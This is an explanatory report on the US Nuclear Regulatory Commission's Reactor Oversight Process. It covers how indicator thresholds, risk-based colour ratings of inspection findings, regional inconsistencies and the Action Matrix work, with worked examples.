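value = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000) ÷ (critical hours in the same four quarters)

The designers chose 7,000 hours because it represents a year of operation at 80 percent of capacity. Dividing by critical hours keeps a plant from looking good merely because it was shut down for half the year. Scrams count whether an automatic system or an operator triggered them.

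Suppose a reactor was critical for 7,200 hours in the last four quarters and had three scrams. Its indicator value is 3 × 7,000 ÷ 7,200 = 2.92, which is Green because it is just below the White threshold of 3.0. A fourth scram would raise the value to 3.89 and turn the indicator White. With the same number of critical hours, it would take seven scrams to reach Yellow (6.81) and 26, or one every two weeks, to reach Red (25.3).

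The number of hours can change the colour when the indicator is near a threshold. If a long refuelling shutdown had reduced the hours to 6,500, three scrams would have given 3.23, and the indicator would have been White. The date of the oldest scram matters too, because each quarter the newest data replace the oldest. If the reactor has one more scram this quarter, the total rises from three to four if the quarter that drops out had none, but the total and the colour stay the same if that quarter had one.

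### The line between Green and White

The staff based the first threshold on plants' past performance. NEI supplied charts of the highest value each plant had recorded for each indicator, and the staff picked a value, rounded to at most two significant figures, that would have put about 95 percent of plants in the Green band. They decided against using the average plus two standard deviations because a few very bad plants would have raised it and made the threshold more lenient. For two indicators, unplanned power changes and safety system functional failures, they did use the average plus one standard deviation, based on data from July 1995 to June 1997. Just before the process started, they reviewed newer data and tightened the threshold for power changes from 8 to 6.

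A White indicator of this sort means that the plant's result would have been unusual in the American industry of the 1990s, though the NRC still considers it acceptable. The staff checked their White thresholds in risk models and found that operating at the threshold would raise a plant's core damage frequency by less than 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year. But if the whole industry was careless about something in the 1990s, the threshold would count that carelessness as normal. The threshold is also fixed, so every plant can be Green at once.

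Counts this small depend heavily on chance. Suppose that scrams happen at random, that a well-run reactor averages one a year, and that four in a year turn its indicator White. The reactor would have about a 2 percent chance of a White result in any one year, so 95 such reactors would produce about two false alarms annually. If a reactor's true scram rate doubled, its chance of a White result would be only about one in seven. A single year's Green result is therefore weak evidence that a plant has not become worse.

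### The Yellow and Red lines

For scrams and the availability of safety equipment, the staff could use probabilistic risk assessment. They raised the number of scrams per year in a plant's risk model until the core damage frequency had increased by 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and used that number of scrams for the Yellow threshold. They found the Red threshold the same way, using an increase of 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year. A national laboratory in Idaho had 13 suitable models, seven simplified versions built by the NRC and six from licensees. NEI provided results from another 12 licensee models.

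No regulation defines how much risk is unacceptable, so the staff took a number from the NRC's guidance on permanent changes to a plant. Under that guidance, the agency may accept a change that adds between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year to the core damage frequency, subject to conditions, but not one that adds more. The staff argued that uncorrected poor performance would have the same effect as a permanent change. They set the Red threshold at ten times the Yellow increase because they thought truly unacceptable performance would add far more than 1 × 10⁻⁵, and because they wanted to limit false alarms.

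A Yellow scram indicator therefore means that if a typical plant kept having scrams at the reported rate, its estimated chance of core damage would be at least one in 100,000 per year higher than normal. A plant with a Yellow indicator may never have come close to an accident. The threshold is the same for all plants, although the same scram rate can add much more risk at one plant than at another because their equipment differs.

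Most scrams end safely, so in the models only a very large number of them raised risk enough for Red. This put the threshold at 25, which Dicus, one of the commissioners, had criticised as meaningless.

The NRC has also described the colours inconsistently. In the technical basis, White means a minimal reduction in the safety margin, Yellow a significant reduction and Red an unacceptable loss. The NRC's public description applies "minimal" to Yellow and "significant" to Red, and does not mention a reduction for White. A reader who relied on the public description would take a Red indicator less seriously than the designers intended, although the designers also held that a plant with a Red indicator would still have some margin left before it posed an undue risk to the public.

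### Licence limits and expert judgment

The thresholds for the two barrier indicators come from the plant's licence, which limits how much of the reactor's cooling water may leak and how radioactive the water may become, since radioactivity in the water is a sign of damaged fuel rods. White begins at half the limit and Yellow at the limit. The staff saw no need for a Red threshold, because a plant that exceeds the limit must soon shut down anyway. These thresholds show how close a plant is to breaking its licence, but they are only indirectly connected with risk. The NRC acknowledges that plants typically operate far below such limits, so a plant's leakage could grow several times over and still be Green.

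Emergency preparedness had neither a risk model nor a suitable legal limit. For drill performance, the staff estimated past success from inspection reports on exercises between 1994 and 1997. They assumed that each exercise gave the licensee ten opportunities to classify the emergency, notify the authorities or recommend protective measures for the public, and that inspectors had reported every significant failure. On that basis they counted 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96 percent.

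They then took the square root of the success rate as its standard deviation, got 9.7 percentage points, and subtracted this from the average to reach about 87 percent, which they rounded up to 90. The NRC concedes that the method may not be rigorous, and the formula is wrong. The staff expected a typical plant to have about 120 opportunities in two years. With a true success rate of 96 percent, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the 90 percent threshold is more than three standard deviations below the average. The threshold may still be sensible, since plants differ for reasons other than chance, but the calculation does not justify it. A better reason to accept it is that a panel of NRC, state and industry experts endorsed it as a high standard.

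A licensee could satisfy this indicator with one well-rehearsed team, so the staff added the indicator for drill participation. They had no past data for it. The NRC proposed 80 percent as the White threshold and the industry accepted it, although some inspectors thought it too lenient to be meaningful. Panels of NRC and industry experts also chose the thresholds for the two radiation indicators, after reviewing several years of plant records.

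In April 2026 NEI asked the NRC to abolish the indicator for scrams with complications, which counts scrams in which the operators had extra difficulties, such as a loss of the main water supply or of power to emergency equipment. One reason was that the indicator's threshold does not come from a risk calculation. Riti (2026) wrote in NEI's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* that the ordinary scram indicator already includes these events and that the NRC inspects every unplanned scram. He added that the definition causes constant argument, and that four of the eight questions licensees had submitted about indicators since 2022 concerned this one.

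The definition does seem troublesome, but the two indicators are not interchangeable. A reactor with two complicated scrams in 7,200 critical hours would be White on this indicator but Green on the ordinary scram indicator, where its value would be 1.94. Before adopting the indicator in 2007, the NRC tested it on several years of events. The indicator identified every accident sequence precursor that involved a scram and for which there was enough information. An inspection might find the same problem, but an inspection finding requires a failure by the licensee, while the indicator counts the event regardless of fault.

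The argument about risk would also apply to much of the system. Only six of the 16 public indicators (counting the performance index as five) have any threshold calculated from core damage frequency. One design principle was that a colour should have the same safety significance whether it came from an indicator or an inspection. The NRC therefore treats a White for poor attendance at drills as equivalent to a White for unreliable emergency generators, although it has calculated the risk only for the generators.

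### The Mitigating Systems Performance Index

The original indicators for standby equipment measured the percentage of time the equipment was unavailable. In April 2006 the NRC replaced them with the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, which converts breakdowns and time out of service into an estimated change in core damage frequency. Each reactor has five indices, which cover emergency electrical power, high-pressure water injection, two systems that remove heat from the reactor, and the cooling water that other safety equipment needs.

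The index for a system is the sum of two parts, which NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) calls the unavailability index and the unreliability index. In simplified form:

MSPI = Σ B × (U − U₀) + Σ B × (R − R₀)

U is the fraction of time that a piece of equipment was out of service, such as for maintenance. R is the estimated probability that it will fail when needed. U₀ and R₀ are baselines that represent normal industry performance. B is the equipment's weight in the plant's own risk model, equal to the rise in core damage frequency if the equipment went from certain to work to certain to fail. The licensee adds up (Σ) the results for all the equipment in the system.

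An example with invented numbers can use the plant from the earlier explanation of risk assessment, which loses power from the grid 0.05 times a year and fails to restore it in time in one case out of five. Suppose that each of its two emergency generators is normally out of service 1.2 percent of the time and fails to work another 2 percent of the time, for a total of 3.2 percent. If one generator were certain to fail, safety would depend on the other, so the weight of each is

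B = 0.05 × 0.032 × 0.2 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

Over 12 quarters with 21,600 critical hours, the first generator is out of service for 324 hours (1.5 percent) and the second for 216 hours (1.0 percent). Several failed tests also raise the estimated probability of failure from 2.0 to 2.3 percent for both. The contributions are:

| Source | Difference from baseline | Contribution per year |
|---|---|---|
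| First generator, time out of service | +0.003 | +0.96 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Second generator, time out of service | −0.002 | −0.64 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Failures, both generators | +0.003 each | +1.92 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | +2.24 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is above 1 × 10⁻⁶ and below 1 × 10⁻⁵, so the indicator is White. Without the failures, the total would have been 0.32 × 10⁻⁶, well within Green. The second generator's good record partly offsets the first one's poor record. This makes sense if the aim is to estimate the whole system's risk, but it can hide a neglected generator.

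For this index, even the White threshold is an amount of risk. The calculation allows for differences between plants, so the same number of generator failures produces a higher value at a plant that depends heavily on its generators than at one with several alternatives. But the index relies on the plant's risk model, and if the model gives a pump too little weight, the pump can fail repeatedly with hardly any effect on the index. To guard against this, a system that exceeds a separate limit on component failures becomes White whatever its calculated risk.

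New reactor designs present another difficulty, because their estimated risk may be a tenth of an existing plant's or less. An increase of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year in core damage frequency raises the risk by half at a plant that starts at 2 × 10⁻⁵, but makes it six times as high at a new plant that starts at 2 × 10⁻⁶. NRC staff considered measuring changes relative to each plant's normal risk but concluded in 2013 that the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. In 2018 they recommended not applying the index to the AP1000, a new design whose safety systems rely more on natural forces such as gravity than on pumps. They saw no need for a replacement indicator.

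## How inspection findings are rated by risk

NRC inspectors find problems as different as a leaking pipe and a badly written procedure. To compare them, the agency's staff use the significance determination process, in which they estimate how much risk the licensee's mistake added and give the finding a colour. NRC managers no longer vote on grades for broad areas of a plant's work, as they did under SALP, but the agency still relies on judgment at several points between finding a problem and assigning its final colour.

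### Performance deficiencies

Suppose the fan belt on an emergency diesel generator breaks during a routine test, and an inspector learns that mechanics had fitted it badly. In a post on the NRC's blog, Uselding (2015) gives a similar case as a real example of a White finding.

The inspector first asks whether there was a performance deficiency. The NRC's *Issue Screening* (2025) defines this as a licensee's failure to meet a regulatory requirement or one of its own standards, where the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. Here the deficiency is the bad maintenance, not the broken belt that resulted from it.

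If the belt had broken because of a hidden manufacturing flaw that no reasonable check would have revealed, there would be no finding and so no colour, however much danger the plant had been in. According to the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the agency might deal with such a flaw in other ways, such as by writing a new regulation. The colour of an inspection finding therefore reflects how well the licensee did its job, and a dangerous plant could in principle have no findings.

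The NRC also keeps an older system of severity levels and fines for violations that were wilful, had actual consequences or obstructed the agency's work.

### The more-than-minor test

A deficiency becomes an inspection finding only if it is more than minor. Until May 2026, inspectors decided this by asking three questions, and one yes was enough:

- Could someone reasonably view the deficiency as a precursor to a significant event, such as core damage or a release of radiation above legal limits?
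- If nobody corrected it, could it lead to a more significant safety concern?
- Did it affect something that a cornerstone depends on, and did it harm that cornerstone's objective?

The fan belt easily passes on the third question because the generator belongs to the mitigating systems cornerstone and could not do its job. A maintenance record with a missing signature is harder to judge. The NRC told inspectors to look for a "meaningful and substantive" loss of safety margin and gave them examples to compare with their own cases. For the second question, inspectors were normally to treat a human error as a one-off unless they had evidence it was likely to happen again.

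The manual stated that inspectors would sometimes reach different answers, instructed them not to spend much effort on the question, and left the final decision to the manager who signed the inspection report. Licensees have to correct even minor violations, but inspection reports normally leave them out. In 2026 the NRC dropped the three questions and moved the test into the significance determination process. The NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026) describes the change as an attempt to reduce subjectivity.

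### From screening to a preliminary colour

The inspector next identifies the cornerstone and the matching set of criteria. The manual has separate sets for a running reactor, a shut-down reactor, fire protection, the containment building and several other subjects. If the answers to the screening questions show that the deficiency cannot have added much risk, the finding is Green and the rating is finished.

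Nearly all findings are rated Green. Uselding counted 428 Green findings, 13 White and two Yellow for 2015. One of the Yellow findings concerned seals that would not have kept floodwater out of a room full of electrical equipment. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (2021) found no Yellow or Red findings from 2017 to 2020.

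If initial screening does not rate a finding Green, a board of NRC managers normally checks the reasoning so far and plans the remaining work. A senior reactor analyst, one of the agency's risk specialists, then does a detailed risk evaluation, using probabilistic risk assessment to compare the plant's actual condition with the condition it should have been in. A second analyst reviews the result, checking whether the main assumptions are reasonable and whether others would be equally valid.

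The evaluation goes to a panel of four managers. They represent the office responsible for the inspection, the oversight programme, the relevant technical specialty and the enforcement office. Each must at least generally accept the decision, though they don't have to be unanimous. If they cannot agree after two meetings, they pass the dispute to more senior managers. This process gives the finding a preliminary colour.

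### The risk bands

For problems that a risk model can handle, the colour depends on the increase in core damage frequency, averaged over a year:

increase = (frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × (days the fault lasted ÷ 365)

Suppose that the plant's normal core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year, that it rises to 3 in 100,000 while the generator cannot work, and that this lasts 73 days, or a fifth of a year. Then

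increase = (3 × 10⁻⁵ − 1 × 10⁻⁵) × (73 ÷ 365) = 4 × 10⁻⁶,

or 4 in a million, which is White. The table shows the bands, and how long this particular fault would have to last to reach each of them.

| Colour | Added core damage frequency per year | Added large early release frequency per year | Duration of the example fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Up to 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Up to 18 days |
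| White | Above 1 × 10⁻⁶, up to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Above 1 × 10⁻⁷, up to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 19 to 182 days |
| Yellow | Above 1 × 10⁻⁵, up to 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Above 1 × 10⁻⁶, up to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 183 days or more |
| Red | Above 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Above 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Not within a year |

Large early release frequency is the estimated chance per year of an accident in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get to safety. The NRC needs this second scale because a hole in the containment building may make a release much more likely without changing the chance of core damage. Its limits are ten times stricter than those for core damage frequency.

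The formula treats a severe fault that lasts a short time like a mild one that lasts longer. A fault that added ten times as much risk as the broken belt but lasted only 7.3 days would also come to 4 in a million. This makes sense as a measure of risk, but as a measure of the licensee's work it depends heavily on luck. If two crews fit a belt equally badly, a plant whose next test is a week away may get a Green finding, while one whose test is three months away gets a White. The same mistake would also add less risk at a plant with a spare generator.

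Each band above Green is ten times as wide as the one below it, so an estimate near the middle of a band can be somewhat wrong without changing the colour. The example finding would stay White unless the true increase was less than a quarter of the estimate or more than two and a half times as large. Near a boundary, a much smaller error can change the colour.

The NRC's verbal labels have become milder. In the 2025 edition of its screening manual, White meant "low-to-moderate" significance and Yellow meant "substantial". In the 2026 edition, they mean "low" and "moderate", although the NRC says its 2026 revision did not affect how staff evaluate findings above Green.

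### How a licensee can contest a colour

If the preliminary colour is White or worse, the NRC explains its reasoning to the licensee in a letter. Under the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026), the licensee should say within ten days how it intends to respond. It can reply in writing or request a Regulatory Conference, a formal meeting where it presents its own analysis. Either should be completed within 40 days of the licensee receiving the letter. The licensee might argue, for example, that operators could have replaced the belt before the fuel overheated. If the new information persuades the staff to change the rating to a different colour that is still White or worse, they need the panel's approval.

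A licensee that still disagrees with the final colour can appeal, unless it declined both the conference and the written reply. This condition discourages companies from saving their best arguments for the appeal.

Members of the public may watch and record a conference, unless it concerns security, but may not take part. At the later stages, the only outside party with a formal say is the licensee, which benefits from a lower rating. An advocacy group that thinks a finding's colour rating is too low cannot formally reply or appeal, as the licensee can. NRC employees who disagree with an early screening result can take it to a review board, so there is some pressure for higher ratings within the agency.

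### Areas without a risk model

Core damage frequency cannot measure how serious a faulty emergency plan is, because the plan matters only once an accident is under way. Core damage frequency also leaves out a worker's radiation dose during routine maintenance. A model of equipment failures cannot easily predict what an attacker would do.

In these areas the NRC uses decision tables and flowcharts. The inspector answers questions about what failed and how badly, and the answers determine the finding's colour. A simplified table for emergency planning might give White if a required part of the plan was weakened and Yellow if it would not have worked at all. The NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* applies defence in depth, meaning the layers of protection that stand in an attacker's way.

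People chose the boundaries in these tables by judgment, as they did for many of the indicator thresholds, so the colours are not strictly comparable with those based on core damage frequency. The NRC notes that its numerical scale does not apply to every cornerstone.

Changes to the tables can also change the number of serious findings, even when the plants themselves do not change. King reports that the NRC has issued about 70 percent fewer findings above Green per year since 2015 than it did from 2000 to 2014. He attributes much of the decline to improvements in the plants, but some of it to the NRC's re-evaluation of its thresholds for security.

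There are still practical reasons to use one set of colours. If the NRC left these findings unrated, it would have no fixed basis for responding to them, and licensees might give less attention to emergency planning than to pumps. A rough scale avoids both problems, as long as nobody adds up colours from different cornerstones as if they measured the same thing.

The NRC has a separate procedure for unusual findings that none of its ordinary tools can rate. *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* describes these as findings whose significance is hard to estimate with the available risk models. To prevent staff from using the procedure to avoid unwelcome results, the NRC forbids them to use it merely because another method's result seems too high or too low. In such cases, they must keep the original colour and request a formal exception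 to the response it triggers.

### Disputes and delays

Detailed evaluations can take most of a year. The NRC's deadline in the 1999 pilot was 120 days, but its goal is now to settle each case within 255 days of identifying the problem. When the NRC revised its procedure in 2005, it attributed delays to complex issues, missing tools, a lack of expertise and the high significance of some findings. The last cause means that the most important findings may take longest to rate. The NRC's instructions on appeals (2024) still warn staff against letting a case become a protracted review.

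The NRC has responded mainly by managing the work more closely. Since 2018 its review boards have planned each evaluation at the start. Staff must also base their decisions on the best information available at the time rather than wait for more. If the uncertainty leaves several colours possible, the panel can issue a preliminary rating of "greater than Green" and ask the licensee for the missing facts.

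A licensee must correct any violation, whatever its colour, even during a long dispute. But the dispute delays the final judgment about the licensee. By the time the NRC confirms a White finding, the poor work behind it may be a year or more in the past, and the plant may have become better or worse since then.

### How long the fault existed

The most important assumption is often the exposure time, the period during which the equipment could not perform its function. The NRC includes repair time in this period. Inspectors usually know when a fault was found but may not know when it began.

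In the example, the estimate of 4 in a million assumes that the generator was useless from the day the mechanics fitted the belt. Suppose the generator passed a test 30 days before the belt broke. The licensee could argue that the generator must have been working then, which would limit the exposure time to 30 days and the increase to 1.6 in a million. The finding would still be White. If the licensee persuaded the NRC to assume that the belt gave out halfway through those 30 days, the exposure time would be 15 days and the increase 0.8 in a million, which is Green.

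The NRC could reply that a short test does not prove that a badly fitted belt would have lasted through a long power cut, and that the full 73 days should count. A better risk model cannot settle this, because the dispute is about how long a belt that has since broken would have kept working. The finding's colour depends on which engineering argument the panel finds more convincing.

The NRC's main safeguard is to make such assumptions visible. Its analysts must identify the important assumptions and show how the result would change if they were wrong. The second analyst also compares the evaluation with similar past cases. Panel members must take a course on spotting the most important assumptions, but only once. These steps make an arbitrary choice easier to notice and challenge, but they cannot supply the missing fact.

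### GAO's study of regional differences

One complaint about SALP was that regional offices treated similar problems differently. The new process was supposed to end this, but it left the more-than-minor test to individual inspectors and their managers. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, four senators asked GAO to review the NRC's oversight, and GAO published the results in *Nuclear Power* (2013).

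GAO's staff analysed the NRC's data on findings, violations and inspection hours, visited five plants in several regions, and interviewed NRC officials and industry representatives. They separated "escalated" findings and violations from the less serious "nonescalated" ones, which made up 98 percent of the total. The regional figures for the nonescalated group, covering 2000 to 2012, appear in CBS News' *Nuclear plant safety reports show wildly varying results*, an Associated Press account of the GAO report:

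| NRC region | Reactors | Nonescalated findings and violations | Per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 21 | 3,225 | 153.6 |
| Midwest | 24 | 3,148 | 131.2 |
| Northeast | 26 | 2,518 | 96.8 |
| Southeast | 33 | 1,885 | 57.1 |

The West had 2.7 times as many findings per reactor as the Southeast. Each region had thousands of findings, so chance cannot explain a gap this large. NRC officials suggested that some regions had older reactors or spent more time on inspections, but GAO found that the data did not support either explanation, and the West had the most findings despite having the fewest inspection hours.

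GAO thought that ownership might explain part of the difference. Companies with several plants were most common in the Southeast, and a large owner may have more resources for maintenance. GAO suspected that the rest arose because the regions interpreted the rules differently and the West enforced them more aggressively.

The more serious findings support this suspicion. They varied less between regions, which the NRC attributed to their deeper review. If plants in the West had really been 2.7 times as badly run, serious findings should have shown a similar gap. There were roughly 200 of them, enough to make such a wide gap obvious. However, GAO did not have inspectors from different regions rate the same problem, so its evidence for inconsistent judgment was indirect.

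These regional differences make it risky to compare plants by their number of Green findings. The five sites with the most nonescalated cases per reactor were all in the West or the Midwest. Cooper in Nebraska had the most, at 363, but that was more than twice the average for its region, so location alone doesn't explain its count. River Bend in Louisiana had 240, and its region's inspectors may account for much of the gap between that and the national average of about 104.

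How much the regional differences matter for safety depends on whether Green findings point to more serious problems. Lochbaum told the Associated Press that tolerating minor problems sets the stage for major ones. If so, inspectors in the Southeast may have been missing early warnings. But multiple Green findings do not add up to a White one. According to the NRC's history of the process, the commissioners told the staff in 1999 to stop looking for a way to calculate the combined risk of many small problems. The regional differences therefore distorted the public record of small problems more than the colour ratings of serious ones.

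### The NRC's response, 2013 to 2015

The NRC (2013) accepted that the regions differed and agreed to find out why, but maintained that the oversight process as a whole was "reliable and effective". Its staff then gave participants from headquarters and all four regions the same practice cases and asked them to identify the performance deficiencies and rate their significance, a kind of test GAO had not run.

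The NRC's *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015) reports that the exercise and discussions with inspectors and managers confirmed that the regions applied some of the guidance differently. The agency's full study, *Analysis of the Causes of the Regional Differences* (January 2015), recommended clearer procedures and standardised training, among other things.

In 2015 the NRC gave inspectors new guidance and training on the more-than-minor test. According to King, the gap between the regions had peaked in 2013, and the training made decisions noticeably more consistent. The training was also one of several reasons the number of Green findings began to fall in 2015. We cannot tell from the regions' closer agreement alone whether the stricter or the more lenient inspectors had been right.

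In 2021 the NRC's Office of the Inspector General concluded that staff were screening problems in accordance with the guidance. This offers limited reassurance, because the guidance left enough room for judgment that two inspectors could both follow it and disagree. The auditors also found that staff had made clerical errors when entering 50 of 142 violations from the separate severity-level system into the agency's database.

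The training was held only once, and King says its effect faded as experienced inspectors left. Between 2015 and 2023, several surveys and evaluations again raised concerns about inconsistent use of the test. King's staff still considered the three questions open to subjective interpretation, which was one reason they proposed replacing them.

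## The Action Matrix and its graded responses

Once an indicator or inspection finding has a colour, the NRC uses the Action Matrix, a table with five columns, to decide how to respond. Staff place each reactor in a column according to its inputs, the colours of its indicators and findings. The column determines how much extra inspection the plant receives and the seniority of the NRC official who deals with the licensee.

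### The five columns

The table below simplifies the original matrix of 2000, which appears in the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023). In that matrix, two White inputs or one Yellow made a cornerstone "degraded", and five or more quarters in that state made it "repetitive". The performance areas are reactor safety, radiation safety and safeguards.

| Column | Inputs | Who meets the licensee about its performance | Supplemental inspection | Further action open to the NRC |
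|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | All Green | No special meeting | None | None |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or two Whites in a performance area, in different cornerstones | Branch chief or division director in the regional office | Procedure 95001 | None |
| 3. Degraded cornerstone | One degraded cornerstone, or three Whites in a performance area | Division director or head of the regional office | Procedure 95002 | None |
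| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Several degraded cornerstones, a repetitive case, several Yellows, or one Red | Head of the regional office or the NRC's top staff official | Procedure 95003 | Demand for information, confirmatory action letter, or order |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | Senior managers' judgment | The commissioners | Not specified | Order to change, suspend or revoke the licence; the plant may not run |

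A confirmatory action letter records what the licensee has promised to do. The columns have kept their basic order, but under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), White inputs alone can no longer move a plant beyond Column 2.

Regional staff review every plant within five weeks of the end of each quarter, and they can move a plant within the matrix between reviews when a finding becomes final. The NRC's senior managers meet once a year to discuss the worst plants, as they did when the agency kept a watch list. They now check whether the agency's response under the matrix was appropriate instead of rating the plants themselves.

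The response becomes less automatic as the problems become more serious. In March 2001 the NRC added a note that the further actions in Column 4 were not mandatory, and today the only one it must take is to issue a confirmatory action letter. For Column 5, the staff tried to write objective criteria but gave up and listed examples instead, such as repeated significant violations or a loss of confidence that the licensee can run the plant as designed. They left the decision to senior managers. The owner of a plant in Column 4 therefore knows which inspection to expect but not whether the NRC will order a shutdown.

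Jackson had wanted the commissioners to step in before a plant's performance became unacceptable. Under the original matrix, they met the licensee only when a plant was in Column 5. Since November 2007 the NRC has also expected the managers of a Column 4 plant to meet the commissioners, normally within six months.

### Supplemental inspections

The three inspection procedures differ in how much the NRC relies on the licensee's own diagnosis. Under procedure 95001, the licensee investigates why the problem occurred, and inspectors check whether its fix will keep the problem from recurring. The NRC considers this enough for one or two White inputs because they probably reflect isolated mistakes.

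Under 95002, the licensee must also look for causes its problems share. Inspectors independently assess how far the problems extend. For example, if mechanics had fitted one generator's fan belt badly, inspectors might check the belts on other equipment.

A 95003 inspection examines how widespread and how deep the plant's problems are. Inspectors also assess whether the NRC responded properly to the decline before the plant reached Column 4. Senior officials then decide whether to take further action, up to ordering a shutdown. The NRC now advises its regional offices to consider sampling the plant's work before the licensee has finished its own analysis, so that officials can judge whether the reactor should keep running.

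A plant that fails a supplemental inspection stays in its column, and the NRC schedules another inspection. To leave Column 4, the licensee must also complete the improvements listed in its confirmatory action letter. The NRC expects real improvement to take more than several quarters. For up to two years after the plant leaves Column 4, the NRC can spend up to 200 more hours checking that the improvement has lasted.

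### Plants in extended shutdown

The NRC has a separate process, known by its manual chapter number, 0350, for plants that are shut down with serious problems. A plant qualifies if it meets three conditions: it is in Column 4 or 5 or has had a significant accident or fault, its owner has shut it down or agreed to do so, and a regulatory hold such as an NRC order is in force. The process applies only if NRC managers then decide to use it.

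A special panel takes over from the normal assessment process. The licensee writes a plan for improvement and restart, and inspectors work through a checklist of what the licensee must fix before restarting. The NRC still collects the indicators that apply to a reactor that is not running. Before the plant can restart, the head of the regional office must issue a letter explaining why it is ready, and in some cases the commissioners must approve. The panel then decides when the plant can return to the normal process.

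In the NRC's *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (1999), Merrifield asked why such plants had to leave the normal system, and suggested that taking them out would make their treatment inconsistent and more subjective. An example in the current manual partly supports him. It describes two hypothetical plants whose owners shut them down voluntarily and whose commitments the NRC confirms by letter. One stays in the normal process, while the other meets the entry conditions and goes to a panel because managers choose to send it there. However, managers must reconsider every quarter whether a plant under a panel belongs in Column 5.

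### How inputs combined and expired in 2000

A plant with two Whites stayed in Column 2 if they were in different cornerstones, such as one for scrams and one for a faulty generator, but moved to Column 3 if they were in the same cornerstone, such as two for standby equipment. The designers reasoned that multiple problems in one cornerstone suggested more than isolated mistakes, but the NRC later acknowledged that it had no documented technical basis for treating two Whites as equal to one Yellow.

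If a single fault produced both a White indicator and a White finding, the NRC counted it only once. If the colours differed, the NRC used the more serious one.

A finding counted for at least four quarters, even if the licensee fixed the problem immediately. Some inspections took place only once a year, so this kept the result in force until inspectors looked again. It also gave separate findings time to accumulate and reveal a wider problem. (The NRC dropped the four-quarter minimum in 2023, partly to encourage licensees to get ready for supplemental inspections sooner.)

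Unlike a finding, a White indicator stopped counting towards any combination as soon as it returned to Green, but the plant stayed in its column until it passed the supplemental inspection. A licensee could therefore be in Column 2 with every input Green. To get back to Column 1, it needed Green indicators, no unexpired findings above Green, and a successful inspection.

### Deviations

The designers expected that the prescribed response would occasionally be wrong, and allowed the NRC to do more or less than the matrix required if it could justify the difference. Travers reported that the panel evaluating the 1999 pilot had asked for a clear, written procedure for such cases. Since March 2001 the NRC's top staff official has had to approve every deviation.

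Under the current procedure, a regional office that wants to deviate from the matrix writes a memo setting out the plant's problems, the response the matrix requires, the response the office proposes instead, and its reasons. If the top staff official approves, the NRC informs the commissioners and publishes the memo once the licensee knows. Staff must then consider whether the rules need changing. A deviation never changes the plant's column in the matrix, so managers cannot use one to improve a plant's published rating.

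Some extra inspections do not count as deviations from the Action Matrix. When a chemical reaction began to damage the concrete at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, the NRC could add inspections without a deviation because the problem did not reflect on the licensee's performance.

### Two years at a hypothetical plant

The following example applies the rules of 2000 to an imaginary reactor. It uses invented inspection times of 40 hours for a 95001 inspection and 200 hours for a 95002. For simplicity, it ignores the months it can take to settle a colour.

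| Quarter | What happens | Inputs above Green | Column | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, first | Nothing unusual | None | 1 | 0 |
| Year 1, second | White finding for a badly fitted generator belt (mitigating systems) | 1 White | 2 | 0 |
| Year 1, third | A fourth scram turns the scram indicator White (initiating events) | 2 Whites, different cornerstones | 2 | 0 |
| Year 1, fourth | Scram indicator returns to Green; plant passes a 95001 inspection of both problems | 1 White | 2 | 40 |
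| Year 2, first | White finding for a neglected pump (mitigating systems) | 2 Whites, same cornerstone | 3 | 0 |
| Year 2, second | Belt finding expires; plant awaits its next inspection | 1 White | 3 | 0 |
| Year 2, third | Plant passes a 95002 inspection | 1 White | 3, then 2 | 200 |
| Year 2, fourth | Pump finding still counts | 1 White | 2 | 0 |

The pump finding expires at the end of the second year, and the plant returns to Column 1. A branch chief or division director meets the licensee after the first inspection, and the head of the regional office may do so after the second.

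The 240 extra hours are modest compared with the roughly 4,000 hours of baseline inspection that a typical two-reactor site received over a two-year period before the 2026 cuts. But the licensee must also investigate each problem, and then both equipment problems together, before inspectors will clear it.

If inspectors had found the pump fault one quarter later, the belt finding would already have expired, and the plant would have stayed in Column 2 and faced another 40-hour inspection instead of the 200-hour one. On the other hand, if the NRC had also issued a Yellow finding in another cornerstone in the first quarter of the second year, the plant would have had two degraded cornerstones and moved to Column 4.

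### Predictability and its price

The NRC (1999) described its old process as "frequently subjective". That process also relied on fines, which the NRC acknowledges often came long after the violation and cost a company much less than the repairs. The NRC designed the matrix so that licensees would know in advance how it would respond to poor results.

The matrix limits the NRC's leniency. A new improvement plan, of the kind that repeatedly delayed action at Millstone, does not cancel an inspection that the plant's colours have already triggered. Lochbaum called the Reactor Oversight Process the second-best thing the NRC had done in four decades, partly because the agency has to respond more strongly in each successive column.

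Predictability also protects licensees from harsh treatment. A plant with only Green inputs can expect its performance to trigger nothing beyond the baseline programme, even if an inspector dislikes its managers. The NRC can apply the matrix to a finding that involves no rule violation, but in votes published by the NRC (2000), Meserve endorsed the staff's view that any new legal requirement must still pass the usual tests.

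The drawback is that licensees have reason to dispute each colour. A trivial difference in estimated risk can separate a Green finding, which brings no extra inspection, from a White one, which brings a 95001 inspection and a lower public rating. Under the original rules, a second White in the same cornerstone could have far more serious consequences for a licensee than the first, so the licensee had more reason to dispute details such as how long a pump had been broken.

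Publicity is part of that burden. When the NRC stopped publishing its security results, its staff worried that licensees had lost an incentive to do well. The staff therefore arranged to notify state governors when a security problem moved a plant to Column 2, and Congress as well when the plant reached Column 3.

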